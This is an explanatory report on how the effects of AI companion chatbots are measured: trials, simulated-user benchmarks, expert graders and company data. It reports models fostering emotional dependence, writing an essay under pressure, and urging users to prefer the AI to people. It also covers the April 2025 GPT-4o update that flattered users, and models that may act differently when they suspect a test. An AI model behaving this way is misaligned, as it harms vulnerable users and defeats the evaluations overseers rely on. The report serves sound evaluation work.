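Trials of companionship have to run for longer, and their results are less consistent. The most detailed evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set how strongly the AI sought a relationship by using a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that pushes its replies towards or away from a trait. At the high end, the AI joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. At the low end, it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned participants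 to one of five settings, to a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and to an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

People who had a relationship-seeking version became more attached than people who had a relationship-avoiding one. Their sadness when the week's conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and so was their wish for AI companionship in future. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session as the novelty wore off. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version, about one extra person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

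None of this measurably changed people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being). The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the average effect of a warmer AI on ordinary adults over four weeks was very small or nil. People found a moderate level of warmth most attractive, and they became less attached to the warmest version than to the one below it. A developer that chooses a model's personality by asking people which version they like after one conversation would therefore tend to pick the version that produces the most attachment.

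Whether companions help or harm also depends on what people would otherwise do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which 296 new university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after participants had gone back to AI. Most participants had mainly used AI for work and study, and some said they had asked other people for help during the break instead.

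Other trials found benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' emotional and general well-being compared with that of students who did not get the app.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or voice; three types of conversation | No significant effect on four outcomes |
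| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | AI that seeks or avoids a relationship | More attachment, no detectable effect on health |
| Wellness companion in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | College students, six weeks | The app or no app | Better well-being with the app |
| UBC | 296, two weeks | Chatbot, human stranger or journal | Less loneliness only with the human |
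| Kraut and Yang | 625, two weeks | Fourteen days or one day without AI | Less loneliness after the longer break |

In the largest trial, the economic research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A trial with 6,000 people in each of two arms can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so even a detectable rise in loneliness could be slight.

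Small trials, by contrast, give imprecise estimates. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant overall effect on social health among 183 people over 21 days, but a trial of that size can't rule out moderate effects in either direction. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. It estimates a large reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, but the interval, from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, is too wide to show whether the agents reduce or increase loneliness.

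Some experiments do not make the comparison people care about. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain who lived alone. Loneliness fell in the group with an enhanced voice-assistant routine. The other group also used a voice assistant, so the study can support a claim about the enhancement but not about having an assistant at all.

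On balance, these trials give little support to the fear that a few weeks with a chatbot seriously harms the average adult, or to the claim that a general-purpose companion cures loneliness. Evidence of benefit is stronger for therapeutic chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, which researchers have tested in more randomised trials, as the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* notes.

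### Why trials miss rare harm

A product's average effect can be close to zero even when it seriously harms a few people. Suppose that 0.15% of people have a mental health crisis in a given period, and that a product doubles this to 0.30%. Among 100 million users, the product would cause 150,000 extra crises. A trial would need about 15,600 people in each arm to detect the increase.

1. The difference to detect is 0.0030 − 0.0015 = 0.0015.
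2. Chance makes the observed rates vary. If the true rate is *p* and an arm has *n* people, the variance of the observed rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Adding the two arms gives (0.00150 + 0.00299)/*n*, or 0.00449/*n*. The square root of this, about 0.067/√*n*, is the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of the error that chance produces.
3. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the product does nothing. Under this rule, researchers report an effect only if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
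4. The trial should also have 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For that, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all.
5. So 0.0015 has to equal 2.80 × 0.067/√*n*. This gives √*n* ≈ 125 and *n* ≈ 15,600.

Even then, researchers would expect only about 23 crises in one arm and 47 in the other. With 1,000 people in each arm, they would expect one or two crises in one arm and three in the other, and would have at best about a one in ten chance of detecting the doubling. If a fifth of participants dropped out, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues, each arm would have to start with about 19,500 people.

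The number of participants a trial needs grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer. Detecting a rise from one to two cases in 100,000 would take about 2.35 million people in each arm. A regulator should therefore not accept a null result from a trial of 2,000 people as a defence from a company whose product may have triggered a delusion.

A trial of 31,000 people is still possible. At the $4 a week that Velez and colleagues paid for conversations, paying participants for eight weeks would cost about $1 million, plus the cost of surveys, staff and clinical supervision. A large company could also randomise among its existing users, as companies already do in live A/B tests. For the small firm behind Wren, which has $30 million in assets, such a trial would be a serious expense and might need more users than it has.

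Researchers can recruit fewer people by choosing a more common outcome that every participant can report, such as sadness when conversations end, but someone then has to show that it predicts the serious harm. Alternatively, they can recruit people at high risk. A trial would need about 430 of them per arm to detect a rise in the rate of crises from 5% to 10%. This is ethically difficult, because with a rise that large, the trial would be expected to cause 21 or 22 extra people to have a crisis.

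### Who takes part, for how long and with which model

Ethics committees should not let researchers give vulnerable people a product to see whether it harms them, so trials tend to exclude the people regulators worry about most. Kirk et al., Hackenburg et al. and Velez et al. all recruited only adults, so their results do not apply directly to a fifteen-year-old who uses Wren.

The safeguards in a trial also change what participants experience. Kirk and colleagues provided a button that ended the session and alerted the research team, held weekly debriefings, and gave participants information about relationships with AI at the end. Participants pressed the button only for technical faults, which is reassuring about the trial but less so about a commercial app with no researchers watching. Velez and colleagues told people beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, as informed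 consent required, and this may have put some of them on guard.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by withdrawing a product from people who already use it, as Kraut and Yang did, or by adding a protective feature for half of them. If the feature works, the trial reduces harm. Withdrawal carries risks for people who depend on the product, and participants know which group they are in, so their expectations may affect their answers.

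People who volunteer are unusual in other ways. Velez and colleagues sent invitations to 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Compared with voters in general, the people in the trial were more likely to be Democrats and to have voted in 2024. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair within such a group, but it cannot show that others would react the same way.

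Most of the companion trials ran for four weeks or less, while people may keep a companion for years. The appeal of relationship-seeking AI faded with repeated use while sadness at parting grew, which suggests that repeated use can weaken or strengthen an effect. Researchers can cheaply follow up with participants after a short trial, but this measures how long an effect lasts after people stop using a companion, not how it changes as they continue.

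By the time results appear, the company may have replaced the model. Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 on Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading models, and published in December. Their design partly makes up for this because it tested degrees of warmth rather than a brand. They also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, where 0 was Llama's normal conduct and 1 the warmest setting. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, and the 0.5 setting produced the most attachment. A regulator could score a new model in an afternoon and would have reason to look harder at one near 0.5. This would assume that people respond to the new model as they did to Llama.

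### What a company can be held to

A trial is most useful for deciding who should answer for an effect when its arms differ in only one thing, and one party controls that thing. The arms of the trial by Velez and colleagues differed in one paragraph of the system prompt, so whoever wrote that paragraph is responsible for the shift, however small. Kirk and colleagues altered the model's own tendencies, which the model developer controls. Written instructions, which they tried on two other models, also made replies warmer, though less predictably. Both the developer and the firm behind Wren could therefore have to explain why the app claims to have feelings.

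The evidence against other features is weaker. Memory had mostly null effects in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of personalisation with none among 992 people over five days, and found that personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. These results justify testing a companion's memory for longer, but not yet penalising a company for offering it. The link between heavy use and poor outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial also doesn't prove that a daily limit would help. Wren's makers could test this by giving a limit to a random half of their users.

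Reading such results takes training in statistics. The effect of eight weeks of hints counts as significant partly because Velez and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, a test for movement only in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval just touches zero. An official who knew only the headline figure of 1 percentage point for the yes-or-no question would not know that the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the shift could be nil or large enough to decide a close election.

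Evaluating these experiments also takes some knowledge of psychology. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting with the AI using a single statement, and agreement with it rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose a daily paid task as well as the AI. This does not affect the comparison between versions, since everyone lost the same income, but it makes the rise over time harder to interpret. A statistician might not think to ask whether losing the task contributed to the sadness, and a psychologist who did not know which comparisons the researchers had randomised might draw the wrong conclusion from the answer.

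Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, protects against mistaking chance results for real effects. If a product has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The published plan lets readers check whether the researchers set out to test that outcome or picked it afterwards.

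Researchers may depart from their plan, but their report should list the departures. Velez and colleagues list six. One made their tests stricter. A more important one was cancelling a second survey because the first had shown such a small effect, so nobody knows how long the 21-point shift from the open conversation lasted. The plan also did not specify how to convert answers on a five-point scale into votes, so the figures of 1 and 21 points depend on a rule chosen later, though the main results, 0.034 and 0.36, do not.

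A report also has to state how many people dropped out of each arm. If a companion upsets some users and they leave, those who remain will look contented. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, 81% of each arm answered the final survey. In two of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fewer people dropped out of the AI arm than the human arms. The researchers therefore calculated the most this could have distorted the result, and the AI still did better.

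The exact model matters because some models are more persuasive than others. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Velez and colleagues let participants choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a preliminary test, open conversations with these models had shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively. But DeepSeek was the default, and only 28% of participants used Claude even once during the eight weeks. The study's finding about covert persuasion therefore mostly concerns DeepSeek V3.2 with one particular prompt, which the researchers published in full.

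Funding and employment belong in the report because they show who had an interest in the answer. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for the trial of covert persuasion, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported Hackenburg and colleagues. Four of the eleven authors on the paper by Fang and colleagues worked at OpenAI. Readers should know this, although it does not prove bias and the link the paper found between heavy use and worse outcomes is unfavourable to the company.

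Outsiders can run trials like these without a company's permission by building their own chatbot on a commercial or open model. Checking someone else's trial is harder because most of the conversations may be unavailable. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. The institute's policy keeps the other transcripts private, since they often contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Other statisticians can therefore recalculate how far the AI moved people's opinions, but only from the published data and without reading most of what it told them.

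## Tests with simulated users and expert graders

Testers can avoid the cost and ethical risks of large trials by using a simulated user, an AI model instructed to play a person in a test conversation. A bad reply then hurts nobody, and testers can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone.

### From an effect to a score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Wren fosters emotional reliance in teenagers. She cannot observe reliance directly in a transcript, so she has to pick behaviours she expects to cause it, such as using pet names or claiming to understand a teenager better than her friends do. ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released in October 2026, has 809 metrics, each describing a behaviour. Of these behaviours, 460 are helpful ones that a model should show and 349 are harmful ones that it should avoid. The metrics cover psychological, physical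 and social effects and come from 26 benchmarks, including KORA (risks to children), HealthBench (medical conversations), VERA-MH (suicide risk), a Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms, and newly submitted benchmarks on emotional dependence and cognitive offloading. An AI model drafted the metrics, and experts on the team revised, merged or removed them.

The tester then writes scenarios. Each needs a persona, a reason for talking to the chatbot, and a few planned moves that give the chatbot a chance to fail. In Wren's case, a lonely fifteen-year-old might mention at the third turn that a classmate has invited her out, and ask whether Wren would miss her. For ImpactBench, an AI model wrote three scenarios per metric, each with one version for teenagers and one for adults. The planned moves made the test more repeatable. Repeated runs of the same scenario differed on whether the conversation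 had covered its objectives about 19% of the time without planned moves and about 6% of the time with them.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user for up to six turns. The team chose it after five experts rated six candidates for realism without knowing which model was which. Each of the ten models under test had 4,854 conversations, for a total of 48,540.

Experts could not read 48,540 conversations, so another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the transcripts using a rubric, a written rule for deciding whether the behaviour occurred. It received the transcript and the rubric, but no information about whether the behaviour counted as good or bad. When it graded 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of them.

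The last steps are to compare the AI grader with human experts and to combine the verdicts into pass rates. Both involve more judgement than they seem to.

### What ImpactBench found

The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%.

| Model | Helpful behaviour shown (%) | Harmful behaviour avoided (%) | Harmful behaviour avoided, all benchmarks weighted equally (%) |
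|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1 | 68.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5 | 49.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 38.7 | 32.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7 | 39.5 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 29.8 | 25.8 |

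The models differ much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. The ranking also depends on the weights, as Luna comes second at avoiding harm if every conversation counts equally but fourth if every benchmark does. The firm behind Wren would do better to look at the metrics for emotional dependence instead of the overall ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on those metrics, avoiding the harmful behaviour in 43 of 72 conversations.

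Learning was the weakest area. The models supported it in 45.9% of conversations and avoided undermining it in 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but it wrote the whole essay when the student pressed. Models also did badly at keeping an emotional distance. They refrained from trying to draw the user back into conversation in only 1.7% of the relevant tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash told a user who felt unheard by a sister that it was a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation."

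Some of the more striking figures come from very few conversations. Models were 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support free of dependence-building language to teenagers than to adults. But each metric had three teenage scenarios and ten models, so 20 points is six conversations out of 30. On harmful behaviour as a whole, the models did slightly better with teenagers. The difference in emotional support justifies a larger test, but it is not strong enough evidence for a rule.

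On a benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every test of harmful behaviour, which looks implausibly bad. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric and the grader before blaming the models. They also warn that none of the failure rates estimates how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, and experts who read a sample of the conversations judged that 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the model.

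### Simulated patients and real questions

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to mental health. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An AI grader scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 risk scales.

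The preprint's main idea is that a reply which would comfort most people can harm someone with a particular vulnerability. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether something is contaminated feels better when the chatbot says it is clean, but the relief makes them more likely to ask again. Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and it tended to increase as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, apart from the Grok models.

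*Nature Medicine* later published a revised version as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). The paper's corresponding author works at Microsoft AI, whose chatbot Copilot was not among the nine chatbots tested.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues tested four chatbots without simulated users or an AI grader. In late 2024 they typed 222 health questions of the kind search engines suggest, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, into the chatbots' public websites. Fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Draelos, also a physician, helped collect the answers but did no grading.

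The physicians found 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet problematic, 27.5% from Gemini, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama. They judged between 5.0% (Claude) and 13.5% (GPT-4o) of answers unsafe, meaning that acting on the answer could harm the patient. Several answers recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant. The most common fault was not asking questions first, such as how old the baby was.

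Draelos and colleagues estimate that even a 5% rate would mean over 2 million unsafe answers a month in the United States. The estimate assumes that people ask chatbots the same questions they ask search engines, which nobody could check without the companies' data. The study also didn't measure how often physicians give unsafe answers to the same questions, so it can't show whether patients would be safer without the chatbots.

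### From the test to the person

Construct validity is the weak point of all these tests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that their metrics are proxies, and they leave the link to users' actual outcomes to future research. The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested one such link, between relationship-seeking conduct and attachment. Outside experts made 33 assessments of whether the example conversations properly tested a metric. They answered yes in 20, were unsure in 10 and answered no in 3.

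The proxy can even give better responses lower scores. A peer reviewer of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* noted that therapists treating psychosis rely on emotional validation, accepting that a patient's fear of being followed is real without agreeing that anyone is following him. A rubric that penalised all validation would mark good therapy as a failure.

Simulated users are also simpler than real patients. Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote each persona around the core features of a condition, but the same reviewer pointed out that real presentations vary with gender, ethnicity and education. The simulated user's instructions forbade requests for explicit methods of self-harm, so the study could not directly test how chatbots answer them. The conversations were also short, at ten turns, whereas people in some recent tragedies exchanged thousands of messages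 with a chatbot.

Another reviewer questioned whether the study had found a loop, since a chatbot that escalated regardless of what the user wrote would have produced the same results. The researchers added an experiment to test whether the conversation would change course if a model rewrote messages to calm it, and this satisfied the reviewer. But the user in that experiment is still a model following instructions, and a real person might respond differently.

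In the original analysis, the test could stop early once the simulated user had obtained a failure, and the researchers then carried the last score forward to the tenth turn. The scores therefore missed any correction the chatbot would have made in later turns, which could make risk seem to build up more steadily than it does.

Most of these tests reach the model through an API, without the prompt, memory and filters of a finished product. ImpactBench therefore provides little evidence about Wren, even if Wren runs on one of the ten models. A tester with access to both Wren and its bare model could learn more by running the same scenarios on each. If only Wren pleads with the user to stay, the likely cause is something the product company added. If both do, the developer must also account for the behaviour, although the product company still chose the model and could have tested it.

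One difficulty in testing a finished product is that it can change during the study. Draelos and colleagues used the public websites, and Meta replaced Llama 3.0 with Llama 3.1 while they were still collecting answers. But testing the product can reveal faults that a test of the bare model could not, such as faults in its alerts. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health against guidelines from 56 medical societies and found that it triggered suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026).

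A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with a real user, the test makes it look safer than it is. It might also look less safe than it is, by acting out the bad behaviour it infers the tester is looking for. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told their simulated users to avoid giving the test away and searched the transcripts for leaked instructions, but they could not determine which models had detected the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues had their grader score signs that a chatbot suspected an audit, a method that catches only the suspicions a chatbot expresses. Even with natural spelling mistakes, a six-turn conversation that goes straight to a sensitive subject may look suspicious. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying the openings of real conversations, with the users' consent, and checking whether the model's behaviour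 changes.

### When experts disagree

An AI grader has to be checked against the grades of human experts, who often disagree with each other. For example, two clinicians who each grade the same 100 replies as safe or unsafe may differ on some of them.

| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: safe** | 70 | 10 |
| **Clinician A: unsafe** | 10 | 10 |

The two clinicians agree on 80 replies. Because most replies are safe, they would also agree most of the time if they graded at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

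1. Each clinician calls 80% of replies safe. By chance, both would say "safe" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies and "unsafe" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%.
2. They actually agree on 80%, which is 12 points better than chance. The largest possible improvement is 100 − 68 = 32 points.
3. Kappa is 12/32 = 0.375, or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

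Suppose a regulator lets a product pass if at most 15% of its replies are unsafe. If a reply counts as unsafe only when both clinicians flag it, the rate is 10% and the product passes. If a flag from either clinician is enough, the rate is 30% and the product fails. If the company hires just one of them, the rate is 20% and the product also fails, though the other clinician would confirm only half of the flagged replies. A pass mark therefore means little unless the regulator also specifies how many experts grade each reply and how to resolve disagreements.

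The example also shows that percentage agreement alone is a poor measure of an AI grader. A program that called every reply safe would never find an unsafe one and would have a kappa of 0, but it would still agree with each clinician 80% of the time, as often as the clinicians agree with each other.

ImpactBench's grader did better, agreeing with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Its kappa of 0.667 implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. But the 19 experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 metrics. Several experts graded the same conversations on four of those metrics, and their agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 on a scale similar to kappa. Agreement was lowest on whether the model had helped a learner to work step by step. The experts also questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, and training the graders would not settle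 that question.

The *Nature Medicine* study is a similar case. For the preprint, a psychiatrist on the team checked the AI grader on conversations chosen as clearly good or clearly bad, and the grader separated the two almost perfectly. The journal's editors asked for a broader check, so the researchers recruited 27 clinicians online to rate single exchanges. The grader's scores correlated with the clinicians' at 0.49, compared with only 0.41 among the clinicians themselves.

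The researchers overrate their grader when they treat the second figure as a ceiling it had reached. Each clinician's score contains some personal error, and comparing two clinicians brings in the errors of both. If those errors are independent, a perfect grader would correlate with a single clinician at √0.41, or about 0.64. The grader's correlation was about three-quarters of that, which is respectable but leaves room for improvement.

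Clinicians seem to find it especially hard to agree on safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, they agreed less about safety than about other qualities of an answer, with kappas of 0.44 to 0.50. Suggested reasons include differences in tolerance for risk and in views on how many warnings an answer needs. OpenAI has also reported disagreement among the clinicians who grade its models' replies.

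Draelos and colleagues could not measure disagreement between graders, because only one physician graded the answers to each question. But that physician graded all four chatbots' answers, so a strict grader was strict with all of them. The comparison between chatbots is therefore more trustworthy than any one chatbot's figure, such as 5% or 13.5%.

A regulator could use disagreement among experts to decide where a pass mark makes sense. The first reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study suggested separating behaviour that is harmful in any context, such as helping to plan a dangerous act, from behaviour whose effect depends on the person, such as reassurance. Experts could set a strict limit on the first kind if they agree on how to recognise it. For the second kind, a company could publish the full spread of ratings, and a regulator could ask it to explain the replies that many experts disliked.

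### Choosing the experts

Medical training helps most when a dangerous reply looks harmless. A physician in the Draelos study noticed that a chatbot's advice on sciatica in pregnancy ignored the possibility of early labour, which a layperson would probably have missed. Draelos and colleagues matched questions to each physician's specialty. The 27 clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study were less well matched: 16 disclosed no specialty, and most of the others were general practitioners or general doctors. They could recognise an obviously unsafe reply, but it takes a specialist to see the problem with reassuring someone who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which most people would do by instinct. The poorer match may partly explain the weak agreement between these clinicians.

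For Wren, the tester would need a child psychologist to judge whether a reply suits a fifteen-year-old. Half the ImpactBench scenarios featured teenagers. The ImpactBench panel had expertise in fields including psychology, communication and human-AI interaction, but its description mentions no specialists in child development.

Persuasion researchers can help write a rubric for manipulative tactics, but testing whether a message changes minds requires an experiment. The grading panel should also include fact-checkers, because a persuasive reply may be full of false claims.

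People who have lived with psychosis, or who have depended on a companion app, know things that professionals may miss. They can point out that a simulated user doesn't talk the way they did, or that a technically correct reply would have felt dismissive. They may also defend a companion that clinicians would call harmful. Testers should report such a conflict as a disagreement about values rather than average it into a score.

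### Repeating the test

Outsiders can repeat most of this work without a company's permission. ImpactBench publishes its metrics, scenarios and transcripts. A full run on a new model takes 4,854 conversations, but someone interested only in emotional dependence needs just the 15 metrics in the benchmark for it, which take 90 conversations. Each conversation has six messages from each side and one verdict, so the total is fewer than 1,200 calls to AI models. Even a study with human graders can have modest research costs. Draelos paid those of the 888-answer study personally, but it took months of physicians' time, and nobody could rerun it every time a company updated its chatbot.

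Anyone repeating a test should also use a different grader. GPT-5.6 Luna graded all ten models in ImpactBench, including itself, and the two models from its own family scored highest. They may have deserved those scores, but a reviewer of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* noticed that Claude consistently rated its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. The two graders' scores still correlated at 0.9, so the choice of grader may affect whether a model passes more than where it ranks.

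Shared data let outsiders check the analysis as well as the conversations. The statistic for differences between the five vulnerabilities is 4.58 in the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* study and 105.72 in the published supplement, although both cover the same number of conversations. Both values are statistically significant. A reader would need the data and code to find out why they differ, and a reviewer confirmed that the researchers had shared them.

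Developers can train their models to pass a test that has been published in full. Weilnhammer and colleagues criticise fixed sets of questions for this reason, but generating new conversations each time, as they did, only partly solves the problem. An oversight body could publish the metrics, the rubric and a sample of scenarios, and keep the remaining scenarios secret until it replaces them. Companies would then know the standard they had to meet but could not train their models on the secret scenarios.

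## Companies' own measurements of products in use

A simulated conversation can show that a chatbot is capable of feeding a delusion, but not how many people this happens to. Counting them requires records of real use, and companies hold almost all of those records. Researchers can study social media partly from the outside, by collecting public profiles. But Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that only the user and the company behind the chatbot can see a chatbot conversation.

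### What only the company can see

The firm behind Wren has conversation logs, A/B test results, complaints, and retention figures, which show how many people come back the next day or month. Complaints are the least systematic of these records, but they may arrive first. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes these emails and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

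Such records are useful only if somebody searches them for the right thing. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The records also leave out most of a user's life. Wren's logs cannot show that the girl has stopped seeing her friends unless she mentions it, or whether a user who stops writing has recovered, lost interest or come to harm. To find out, a company has to ask its users. OpenAI's research with MIT included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users as well as the four-week trial.

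### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. It explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

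The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the company scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

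Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts without any users, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI ran before a release tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users were more likely to come back daily.
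- Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Neither post names the person who made the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not who had the final say.

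The reporters' account also differs from OpenAI's on what the testers knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because overlooking a known warning is worse than failing to notice a problem, but only the internal messages could show which happened.

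OpenAI ran the A/B test to find out whether people liked the new version, and it correctly showed that they did. A larger test would only have confirmed this more precisely. The test did not measure sycophancy, although measures of it already existed, including one that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed in 2022.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and in some cases to try new versions first on users who opt in. The rollback did not undo every update that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was also among "the last couple of" updates he had criticised. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

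### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad replies, and asked outside clinicians to review them. It then used the guides to assess real conversations and to grade an updated version of GPT-5.

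| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Test replies that met OpenAI's standard, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including less explicit signs) | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group. The figures cover a single week. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15%, but if different people did each week, it would approach 8%. OpenAI could work out which is closer to the truth, and would then know much more about what kind of help these users need.

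None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. People plan suicide and develop psychosis without using a chatbot, and some of them now tell a chatbot. But mental health professionals interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range is an estimate of how many people might be susceptible, whereas OpenAI counted people whose messages already showed symptoms.

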